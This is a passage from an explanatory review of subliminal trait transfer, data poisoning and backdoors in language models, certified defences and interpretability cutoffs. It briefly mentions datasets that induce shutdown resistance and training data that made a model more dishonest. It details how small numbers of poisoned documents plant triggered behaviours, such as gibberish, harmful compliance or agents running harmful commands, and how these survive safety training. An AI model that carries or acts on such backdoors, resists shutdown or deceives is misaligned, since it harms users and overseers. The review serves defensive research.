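How well the method works depends on the dataset. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) replicated the result on Tulu 2.5, but on another preference dataset, the best 25,000 pairs increased sycophancy by less than 3% compared with a random 25,000. The full dataset did transmit sycophantic agreement, so the signal may be spread too evenly for any subset to hold much more than its share. If so, removing the examples that contribute most would do little to reduce sycophancy.

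### Rival explanations

The vector account describes a model's outputs but doesn't explain what changes inside the network. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report that the student mainly learns a steering vector, a fixed set of values added to a network's internal activations to shift its behavior. They found that the teacher's system prompt acts much like one such vector, and that fine-tuning gives the student a closely aligned one. Resetting the student's activations along that vector to their original values removed more than half of the trait-related behavior.

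This explanation also predicts which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues extracted a vector for each of 16 animals and added it to an untrained model. Students later picked up most of the animals whose vectors changed that model's stated preference, with a correlation of 0.75. None of the four animals whose vectors had no effect (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) transferred.

Hadley and Gultepe attribute the transfer to accidental connections in the weights. When they added the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student, the transfer became 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model. The noise should have weakened the transfer if it depended on meaningful associations. For example, a teacher that loves cats might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe also found that students of prompted teachers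 did not behave as if they had learned a steering vector, which contradicts Blank and colleagues. The two groups mostly studied different models and measured activations differently, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

*Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) summarizes two proposals from other researchers who looked for the signal in the data. Zur and colleagues suggested that the network's last layer ties some animal names to particular numbers, so raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. Schrodi and colleagues pointed instead to "divergence tokens", the positions where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. Nief and colleagues note that excluding those tokens from training eliminated the effect. This is compatible with a steering vector, which could tip the teacher's choice at those positions. It also means that most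 of each list carries almost no signal.

### Why transfer takes so much data

Published demonstrations of subliminal learning typically use tens of thousands of examples, either because a small dataset contains too little information about the trait or because that information is hard to separate from noise. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested which explanation is right by giving the teacher a known steering vector and measuring how closely the student's learned vector matched it.

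Two groups of students trained on the same number lists. One group learned from the tokens the teacher had written, and the other from the teacher's full probability distribution over possible tokens at each position. With full distributions, a few hundred lists were enough to recover the vector almost perfectly, but with written tokens, recovery still fell well short of that after tens of thousands of lists. A small dataset therefore already identifies the trait, and the extra data mainly averages out the randomness in which tokens the teacher wrote.

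Their analysis explains why this noise is so damaging. At each step, training moves the student in approximately the direction

$$F(\Delta_T - \Delta_S) - \xi$$

where Δ_T is the teacher's vector, Δ_S is the student's vector so far and ξ is the sampling noise. The matrix *F* describes how strongly each component of the vector affects the numbers. A component with a strong effect comes across quickly. To recover one with a weak effect λ, training in effect has to divide by λ, which also magnifies the noise. With *N* tokens, the remaining error in that component is about 1/√(λ*N*), so a component with a hundredth of the effect needs a hundred times as many tokens. Going over the same lists again doesn't help, because the noise in them is fixed, but new answers to the same prompts do.

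These results come from a simplified setting in which the student can learn only a vector. They still suggest that keeping a dataset small offers little protection if the student trains on the teacher's full probabilities.

### The trait that arrives may be a different one

A developer who tests a student only for its teacher's known trait can miss the main change. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained students on data from teachers that each preferred one item from a set of 30 colors, cities or animals. They then measured the change in log-probability of all 30 possible answers. When the teacher preferred emerald, the students' log-probability rose more for "green" than for "emerald".

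In 678 of 900 comparisons, some other trait gained more than the teacher's. Chance alone would produce that result about 97% of the time with 29 competing traits, so the teacher's own trait came first much more often than expected by chance. But the gains also clustered among related traits in all five models tested. Teachers with related traits changed the probabilities of the numbers in similar ways, which is hard to reconcile with Hadley and Gultepe's view that the numbers reflect meaningless connections.

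A student's probabilities can also change in ways that counting its answers would miss. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) compared students of teachers that loved a trait with students of teachers that hated it. Students named crimson as their favorite color in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it and 3% when the teacher hated it. For owls, the figures were 9% and 0%. Yet the students of teachers that hated the trait still gave its name a higher log-probability than the original model did.

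### How fragile the effect is

Small changes in the setup can make subliminal learning disappear. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. In testing, the model named wolves in 97.9% of answers with the same system prompt, but in only 0.9% with Qwen's default one. They found no transfer in Llama 3.1.

The training method also matters. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The rank of this addition limits its complexity. For wolves with the default system prompt, the student's rate was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect vanished when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, so they called subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA.

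Later results make that conclusion look too strong. Morgulis and Hewitt gave the teacher its trait with a steering vector instead of a system prompt. The trait then transferred even when they trained all the weights, and it transferred to Llama and Phi models that had barely responded to prompted teachers. It also transferred with a simpler training algorithm that Blank and colleagues had found ineffective. Morgulis and Hewitt also cite experiments in which transfer occurred at every LoRA rank once the learning rate and the amount of data suited the rank.

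Hu and colleagues found that the data can contain a trait that the student fails to learn. Their Llama students changed very little under the standard procedure, but adding 16 arbitrary tokens to the student's system prompt in both training and testing made the trait appear. A test in which nothing transfers is therefore evidence about one model and one training method, and the same data may have an effect with others.

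### A persona assembled from harmless facts

Ordinary statements in training data can together have an effect that none of them has alone. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a GPT model on 90 harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, such as a favorite composer, presented as the model's own answers. None of the facts mentioned Hitler or politics. Afterwards the model gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views. Owain Evans, who leads the group that ran the experiment, explained in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that many people like Wagner, but the facts together identify one person. The group got similar results with US presidents, including some far more obscure than Hitler.

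This is less surprising given how evidence adds up. Suppose the facts are independent and each is only 1.5 times as likely to be true of Hitler as of an average person. One fact then adds only 0.4 to the log-odds that the answers are Hitler's, but ninety facts add about 36, which multiplies the odds by about 7 × 10¹⁵.

This differs from the number experiments because the connection is a historical fact, so any model that knows enough history could make it. The effect still varies widely between models. Betley and colleagues also trained models on outdated bird names, and *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) notes that this gave GPT-4.1 a broad 19th-century persona but had no significant effect on Qwen3-8B.

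### Filtering examples one at a time

A filter that inspects each example separately would correctly pass all 90 facts. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes a demanding test of such filters. The experimenters had a Gemma model give short answers to everyday questions while expressing a love of Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Stalin or Ronald Reagan. They removed answers containing any of about a hundred telltale patterns for each subject. Then they told another language model exactly what to look for, had it rate each remaining answer three times, and discarded any answer it rated even slightly suspicious.

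The preferences still transferred, including to Qwen and OLMo models. The stricter filter reduced the effect but changed the target in some cases. Models trained on the Catholicism data preferred Eastern Orthodoxy, and those trained on the Stalin data often preferred Lenin. Some of the remaining answers were faintly connected to the subject, such as one in the United Kingdom data that used "a grey, tweed cloak" as a metaphor for winter. Readers disagreed about whether this is the same phenomenon as in the number experiments, because the connections here have a meaning that different models share.

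People also do badly at predicting a dataset's side effects when they can read all of it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for datasets that look ordinary but cause an unrelated behavior, such as resisting shutdown. The search produced 6,575 datasets, each with about 150 prompts and responses. On a sample of 64, machine learning researchers predicted the side effect correctly in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model achieved 86%.

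The datasets came from a deliberate search, so their number can't be used to estimate how often ordinary data has such effects. But such effects do occur by accident. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset that Anthropic used to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills. After releasing the model, Anthropic found that the data had made it more dishonest.

### Examining a dataset as a whole

The simplest way to examine a dataset as a whole is to show a large part of it to a capable model and ask what the data would teach. This works best when the signal has some meaning. In an informal test in the comments on *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, Claude Opus 4.5 read 1,000 examples from each dataset along with an explanation of the method. It identified the United Kingdom and New York City, guessed Russia for Stalin, and missed Catholicism and Reagan. Without the explanation, the model got only one of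 the first three datasets right.

Hu and colleagues developed SALVE, a method that also works on number lists. It searches for the system prompt that would make an unmodified model most likely to produce the dataset. In theory, that is the teacher's own prompt, because any other prompt raises the average loss (the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text) by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's answers and the model's.

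Trying every prompt is impossible, so SALVE first optimizes a "soft prompt", a set of 128 vectors that take the place of words. It then has the model put its system prompt into words. The first result is often generic, so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time and keeps the versions that best predict a batch of 256 training examples.

Hu and colleagues ran SALVE, which puts a soft prompt into words, 20 times on number lists generated by teacher models that favored cats, dogs, eagles or owls. It named the right animal 18 times. An earlier method that also verbalizes a soft prompt did so 17 times, and seven other search methods never did. SALVE succeeded even with datasets that had no visible effect on the student model. It also worked on preference pairs chosen by logit-linear selection. For almost every student model, at least one of three runs produced a prompt from which another model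 could identify the hidden trait, whereas random pairs almost always led to generic prompts.

Hu and colleagues tested SALVE only on datasets built to contain a hidden trait, most of which had a true prompt to recover. A single recovered prompt may describe only the strongest of several effects, and it can include made-up details, such as an unrelated dislike of carbohydrates in one prompt recovered from the sycophancy data. A suspicious result is a good reason to investigate a dataset, but an unsuspicious one is only weak evidence that the dataset is clean.

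### When ignoring weak signals in training data is justified

Finding nothing wrong with individual examples is enough only when they have no common source that could bias them in the same direction. Text written by many unconnected people comes closest to meeting this condition, provided no model was used to select it. If a model wrote, chose or scored the data, developers should assume it may carry that model's traits, including traits that filtering was meant to remove.

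A dataset can be ignored because it is small only if its examples are as uninformative as number lists and the student model learns from written tokens. When the examples have meaning, 90 facts or 150 ordinary-looking answers can be enough to change a model's behavior.

In other cases, the developer has to measure the combined effect by training one model with the suspect data and another with comparable data from a different source. The developer should test both models with the deployment system prompt, include questions close to the subject of the training data, cover related traits, and compare log-probabilities as well as answers. If the two models match, ignoring the individual examples is reasonable for that base model and training method. A different model or method needs a new comparison.

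## A few poisoned documents in a very large corpus

Subliminal learning usually takes thousands of examples from a single source. An attacker who edits public web pages may control far fewer, perhaps a few hundred documents in a corpus of hundreds of millions. The attacker inserts these poisoned documents to plant a chosen behavior in the model. The behavior often stays hidden until a trigger appears, an arrangement researchers call a backdoor. The documents may not be safe to ignore, even though they make up a very small share of the data.

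### The older assumption

Until recently, researchers testing poisoned pretraining data assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. If so, larger models are harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker must supply more documents. At 0.1%, the attacker would need about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each for a corpus of 260 billion tokens, and nearly eight million for 13 trillion tokens.

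In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and each size trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The two smaller sizes also trained on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and corpus size, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and they trained each version with three random seeds.

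The planted behavior was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. To test for it, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model would be choosing among at each step. An increase of 50 meant the text was visibly degraded.

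The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter models and 0.00016% for the largest ones, which had seen more than 20 times as much clean text. Models of different sizes picked up the behavior at about the same stage of training, after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

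### Separating the number from the share

Larger models learn more from each example, which could have offset the extra clean text in the main experiment. The runs with half and double the data help rule this out, because they vary the amount of clean text fourfold without changing the model. Souly and colleagues also resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched languages at similar rates, whatever the share.

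The amount of earlier clean training also made little difference. Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text, with the same learning rate each time, and the model learned the behavior after about four fully poisoned batches in every case. The model did need more poisoned examples in total when many of them shared a batch, perhaps because each batch produces only one update to the weights.

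Fine-tuning gave the same result. Souly and colleagues trained a Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. For GPT-3.5-turbo and the switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80% in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. That is less than 0.1% of the largest dataset.

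For the GPT-3.5-turbo runs, they fitted a formula for the success rate with *k* poisoned examples in a dataset of *n*:

$$\text{success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}}$$

Each additional poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth, which brings the success rate closer to 1. To keep the success rate the same while *n* grows from 1,000 to 100,000, *k* has to rise by only about five. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same range, so this one shouldn't be used to extrapolate far beyond the data.

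The number of poisoned examples needed varies with the training setup and the behavior. Raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number needed for GPT-3.5-turbo from 90 to 20. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested a more harmful behavior in 161 fine-tuning runs. It also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their share of the data, but the attack never worked with fewer than 750, even when they made up 49% of the data.

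These figures also count only documents that reach training, and most planted text does not. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens to text posted in the comment sections of web pages. They estimated that an attempt to post on a randomly chosen page has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the final dataset, because many pages have no comment section and later steps discard most of the rest. Getting 250 documents in would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

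### Why clean text doesn't dilute a trigger

A very small model is enough to show why the share matters so little here. Suppose the log-odds of the planted behavior are *a* + *wt*, where *t* is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. Training adjusts *a*, the general tendency toward the behavior, and *w*, the extra push from the trigger. Let *y* be 1 if a training document shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't, and let *p* be the probability the model currently gives the behavior. With learning rate η, the standard update is

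$$\Delta a = \eta\,(y - p), \qquad \Delta w = \eta\,(y - p)\,t$$

A clean document has no trigger, so *t* is 0 and *w* doesn't change. Even a billion clean documents therefore leave the poisoned documents' effect on *w* unchanged.

Each clean document lowers *a* by an amount proportional to *p*, which soon becomes tiny, so *a* falls only with the logarithm of the number of clean documents. Making the corpus a hundred times as large lowers *a* by about 4.6, and the attacker must add enough poisoned documents to raise *w* by the same amount. While *p* is small, each poisoned document raises *w* by nearly η, so the attacker needs about 4.6/η more of them, whatever the original corpus size.

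Without a trigger, the poison can act only on *a*, where clean documents oppose it directly. The pushes balance when *p* equals the poisoned share of the data. If 250 documents out of 100 million show the behavior, the model learns to show it 2.5 times in a million, and doubling the corpus halves that rate. The percentage assumption is therefore correct for behavior that has no trigger.

In a real network, no weight is used only for the trigger. Training on clean text therefore disturbs the weights that store a backdoor, even though that training doesn't specifically counteract it.

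In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) exactly solved a more realistic model, a classifier with one nonlinear unit, where the attacker can choose both the trigger's strength and the poisoned share π. If the classifier's internal features are fixed in advance, the necessary strength grows in proportion to 1/√π, so cutting the poison to a hundredth requires a trigger ten times as strong. If the classifier can learn its features, one of them becomes a detector for the trigger. The necessary strength then grows only as 1/π^(1/4), and the same cut requires a trigger about 3.2 times as strong.

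In both cases, the loss of accuracy on clean inputs is at most proportional to π². At a share of 0.1%, the loss is on the order of one in a million, too small to notice in testing. Networks trained on standard image datasets showed the same advantage for learned features. These formulas still depend on the share, so they explain why dilution is a weak defense but don't establish that the number of poisoned examples needed is constant.

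### Where the share still matters

Damage to a model's general quality does shrink with dilution. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training tokens and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. It approximately followed a power law,

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

in which *C* and the exponent *a* are constants fitted to the data. Halder and colleagues prove that *a* should generally be 2 if the training problem is smooth. The poison moves the model's weights by an amount proportional to ε, and near the best setting for clean text the loss rises with the square of any such move. A tenth of the poison would then do a hundredth of the damage. Their actual runs gave exponents that weren't whole numbers and that changed with model size and training time. They suggest that this happens because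 rare examples carry much of what a model learns. With any positive exponent, however, a fixed number of bad documents does less and less damage as the corpus grows.

A bias on a narrow subject is harder to classify. Graf and colleagues trained models to favor one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, without any trigger. They used five model sizes and poisoned 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. Because they gave each model about 40 tokens per parameter, the same share means 20 times as much poison for the largest model as for the smallest. Here are the results for those two, in order of the amount of poison:

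| Parameters | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Shift toward the favored company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 points |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 points |

The shift follows the number of poisoned tokens much more closely than their share, and the three sizes in between fit the same pattern. Larger models may learn more from each token, so the comparison is imperfect. But the pattern makes sense if ordinary web text contains few judgments about which of two rival companies is better. A narrow question then works somewhat like a trigger, because little of the clean text is relevant to it. It is therefore probably more useful to distinguish cases by how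 much clean data concerns the same behavior in the same context than by whether there is a trigger.

### Survival through later training

Later training can weaken what an attacker planted. When Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the attack's success rate fell slowly. All the models started close to 100%, but the speed of the decline depended on how the poison had been mixed into the data. With their Llama model, about 100,000 clean fine-tuning examples brought the success rate close to zero.

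Training directly against the behavior works much faster. For the models that switched to German, Souly and colleagues wrote examples of German questions answered in English. Between 50 and 100 of these examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 similar examples nearly eliminated it in Pythia. The developer needed to know which behavior to train against but not what triggered it.

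This may also explain a result in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026). The experimenters fine-tuned models to give harmful answers when a trigger phrase was present, then trained them on clean preference data about harmlessness. They used direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards the trigger no longer worked. Safety training opposes harmful answers directly, so it happens to cover this behavior. The preference for one company in Graf and colleagues' experiment also faded, although their fine-tuning data wasn't designed to oppose it. With 0.1% poison, about 40% of the shift remained in the smallest model and 14% in the largest.

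An action that ordinary safety training doesn't cover can last longer. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a behavior that makes an agent run a harmful command on the user's computer. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% poison, and then turned them into agents using only clean data. This included supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the prompts where at least one attempt ran the command:

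| Parameters | Trigger is a rare string | Trigger can occur in ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

With 32 attempts per prompt, a 0.3% chance of running the command on each attempt would make about 9% of prompts count as successes. Still, the attack became more effective as the models grew, although the corpus and the poison stayed the same size. Without the trigger, the poisoned models ran the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. They also did as well as unpoisoned models on standard tests (58.5% against 58.3% for the largest, after pretraining), so a developer who checked only those tests would see no sign of a problem.

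Hu and colleagues also reduced the poison for the largest model, using the rare trigger and a single random seed. The attack succeeded on 20.0% of prompts when poison made up 0.1% of the corpus, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. They attribute the slight rise to chance. This behavior evidently takes far more poison than gibberish does, since ten times as many documents as in Souly and colleagues' experiment had only a faint effect. The corpus stayed the same size, so these runs can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share.

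Later training can even strengthen a backdoor. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes models given a backdoor through poisoned examples that made up less than 1% of their fine-tuning data. The models almost never showed the planted behavior at first, but ordinary reinforcement learning amplified it. A developer who finds no backdoor before reinforcement learning therefore has to test again afterwards.

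### A formal guarantee of negligible influence

Differential privacy turns "one record hardly matters" into a mathematical guarantee. Let *A* be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. In the form given in *Differentially Private Language Models Benefit from Public Pre-training* (2020), the procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible outcomes,

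$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The guarantee covers every outcome, including "the trained model produces gibberish after this trigger". Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of that outcome by at most *e*^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. If ε is 0.01, the factor is about 1.01, so a probability of one in a million can rise to at most about 1.01 in a million, plus δ.

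The looser limit for groups of records comes from applying this guarantee repeatedly. An analyst can get from a clean dataset *D*₀ to a dataset *D*ₖ with *k* poisoned records by adding them one at a time. Each step multiplies the bound by *e*^ε and adds another δ, which gives

$$\Pr[A(D_k) \in S] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D_0) \in S] + \delta\,\bigl(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\bigr)$$

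With ε = 0.01 and 250 records, the factor is *e*^2.5, or about 12. An outcome that starts at one in a million can't get much above 12 in a million if δ is small enough, which is still a useful guarantee. With ε = 2, the factor is *e*^500, or roughly 10²¹⁷, and the bound is useless because no probability can exceed 1. A guarantee that each record is nearly negligible can extend to hundreds of records, but only if ε is small compared with 1/*k*.

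For VaultGemma, the Google model trained in this way, Sinha and McKenna report an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. One sequence can therefore multiply the probability of an outcome by up to 7.4. With seven sequences, the group formula's bound on an outcome that starts at one in a million exceeds 1, so it rules nothing out. With 13 or more, the δ terms alone exceed 1, and the formula gives no protection against any outcome, however unlikely it was initially.

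One document can exceed that limit. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and a document of that length takes up at least two sequences. VaultGemma's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each copy separately, so a single document could take up 14 sequences. Most documents appear fewer than three times, but even with one copy each, 250 poisoned documents of average length would fill about 500 sequences. To limit their combined factor to 12, ε would have to be about 0.005, or 1/400 of VaultGemma's.

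A model with an empty bound may still be hard to poison, because the noise in its training may well make an attack harder. But the bound can't show that the attack would fail.

Even VaultGemma's level of protection noticeably lowers performance. The model scored 39% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, while an ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 61%. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11% and the Gemma 3 model scored 40%. Sinha and McKenna compare VaultGemma's overall usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

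### Guarantees from voting

Another approach gives a weaker guarantee, but it covers a stated number of poisoned records. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every answer. A poisoned record is in only one part, so it can corrupt only one vote. In the worst case, each corrupted vote moves from the leading answer to the runner-up and reduces the lead by two. So if the lead is at least 2*k* + 1 votes, *k* poisoned records cannot change the answer.

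The leading answer must win by at least 501 votes for the guarantee to cover 250 poisoned records. That requires at least 501 models. With exactly 501, all of them must agree, and each is trained on about 0.2% of the data. With fewer models, the guarantee covers fewer poisoned records.

Generated text adds a problem, because each token depends on the ones before it. If an attacker can change the third token, a guarantee for the fourth that assumes the first three are intact no longer holds. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, developed the first such guarantees for language generation. They distinguish stability, meaning that no token changes, from validity, meaning that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output.

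Validity is often easier to guarantee than stability. Suppose 100 models vote on the next token, with 60 votes for one harmless token, 40 for another and none for a harmful one. Ten corrupted votes could tie the two harmless tokens, so stability holds only up to nine changed records. But the harmful token needs at least 34 votes to win, with the other two at 33 each, so validity holds up to 33 changed records.

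In their experiments, Ghitu and Wicker could guarantee that an agent's tool calls would remain valid despite changes to as much as 0.5% of the dataset. In some settings, they certified more than 90% of outputs over 20 or more tokens against changes to nine records. In tests with actual backdoors, their method reduced the backdoors' success rates from 40–48% to below 6%.

Training takes little more compute than usual, since each model sees only part of the data. Answering takes more, because every model in the group has to run each time. Fine-tuning only part of each model makes answering faster but weakens the guarantee. Ghitu and Wicker's method also protects only the later stages of training. If all the models start from the same poisoned pretrained model, the poison can affect every vote, and no margin is large enough to guarantee the answer.

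### When ignoring a small share of the data is justified

The tiny share of a corpus that poisoned documents make up is a good reason to ignore them when plenty of clean data covers the same behavior in the same context. This applies to damage to general writing quality and to most habits that would appear in everyday use. If the behavior depends on a trigger or on a subject that clean data rarely covers, the documents' share of the corpus is the wrong measure of whether they are safe to ignore.

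The developer then needs an upper limit on the number of documents that one party could have inserted, and evidence that this number is too small to cause the behavior in question. No single threshold works. In the experiments above, 100 documents failed to produce gibberish in pretraining, but fewer than 100 examples changed a model's language in fine-tuning. The developer can limit the number much more easily for data from known and trusted sources than for data from the open web.

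If nobody can limit the number of poisoned documents, it is still reasonable to ignore them when later training has directly opposed the behavior and tests on the final model confirm that it is gone. A formal guarantee is also enough if it covers the whole group, meaning that *k*ε is small and δ is negligible, or that the vote's margin is at least 2*k* + 1. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking each action before it runs, which can prevent the harm even if the backdoor remains.

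## Weak features inside the network

Training shapes a model's behavior by changing its weights, so researchers can also look for the causes of a behavior inside the network, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. A network has too many parts for anyone to examine them all, so researchers usually keep the parts that contribute most to an answer and discard the rest. However, thousands of discarded parts can together account for much of the answer, even if each one is negligible.

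### Features and sparse autoencoders

For every token it processes, each layer of a network produces a list of up to several thousand numbers, called activations. A single number is hard to interpret because it often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across the whole list that correspond to something recognizable, such as a particular city. The main tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2024 sparse autoencoders worked on models with billions of parameters.

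A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations **x** as

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i a_i \mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{e}$$

where **d**ᵢ is the pattern for feature *i*, *a*ᵢ is how strongly that feature is active, **b** is a fixed offset and **e** is the reconstruction error, meaning whatever the features fail to capture. Training makes **e** small while keeping nearly all the *a*ᵢ at zero. One common design computes every *a*ᵢ, keeps the *k* largest and sets the others to zero. Another sets an *a*ᵢ to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned in training. Both designs therefore discard weak features from the start. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied autoencoders of both kinds, including one with about 16,000 features, of which about 60 were active on a typical token.

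### Attribution graphs and their cutoffs

A list of active features doesn't explain how the network got from one to the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a related tool called a transcoder, which imitates part of each layer's computation using sparse features, to build attribution graphs. Each graph shows how a model produced one particular token. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and "error nodes", which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The strength of an edge between two features is the activation of the first multiplied by the weight that connects it to the second. The attention patterns are held fixed, so the input to each feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges.

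Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To make it readable, they score each node by the combined strength of all its paths to the output, then keep the highest-scoring nodes until these cover 80% of the total. This usually removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behavior. For one prompt about an invented acronym, different cutoffs gave these results:

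| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph. Expanding the graph from 27 nodes to 55 raises completeness by about 0.004 per added node, while expanding it from 137 to 236 raises it by only about 0.0004 per added node, so the weak nodes contribute little in this case.

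A cutoff can do much worse when there are more weak features. Suppose 20 features each carry 2% of an effect and another 6,000 carry 0.01% each. Dropping every feature below 0.1% leaves a tidy explanation with 20 features but discards 60% of the effect. Keeping the strongest features until they cover 80% of the effect would retain the 20 strong ones and 4,000 weak ones. That graph would be too large to read, but its size would show how widely the effect is spread.

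Researchers use both kinds of rule, and *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) offers a choice between them. A cumulative rule can also discard the weak features if its cutoff is low. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses cutoffs of 70% and 40%, and in the example above a 40% cutoff would keep only the 20 strong features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) considers only the 7,500 most influential features because the others are "unlikely to be important" and larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

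An 80% rule removes more nodes when influence is concentrated in a few of them. *DifFRACT* (2026) applied one to an image-generating model and kept a median of 310 nodes when tracing features in the image part of the network, but 493 when tracing features in the text part. The text graphs were smaller before pruning, but their influence was spread more evenly.

These influence scores don't include whether an edge pushes the output up or down, so they are the same whether the weak features largely cancel or add up. If the 6,000 weak features in the example push in independent random directions, their total is typically about 0.8% by the square-root law, and dropping them is harmless, but if they all push in the same direction, their total is 60%.

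Whether a feature counts as weak also depends on how finely the tool divides the network. Ameisen and colleagues took 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, because the transcoder had split the concept into narrower features, and larger transcoders split it further. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) suggests that such splitting may partly explain why fewer features passed its thresholds in a Llama model than in Gemma, since the Llama autoencoder had twice as many features. If a finer tool divided a feature that carries 2% of an effect evenly into 200 features, each would carry 0.01%, which is below the 0.1% cutoff.

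### How much behavior survives

Researchers usually test a sparse explanation for faithfulness, or how closely the model behaves like the original when only the retained parts are working. Ameisen and colleagues replaced part of every layer in an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder. The transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 11.5%, yet the model's top next-token prediction matched the original's only half the time. Matches were harder to get because the test used prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. But errors in one layer also disturb the next, so a modest error per layer can become a large one in the output. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average reconstruction error was 21.7%.

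A graph for a single prompt hides this gap because its error nodes supply exactly what the transcoder missed, so the graph reproduces the model's output by construction. In some graphs, error nodes account for most of the computation. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a disguised request for malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, and they couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

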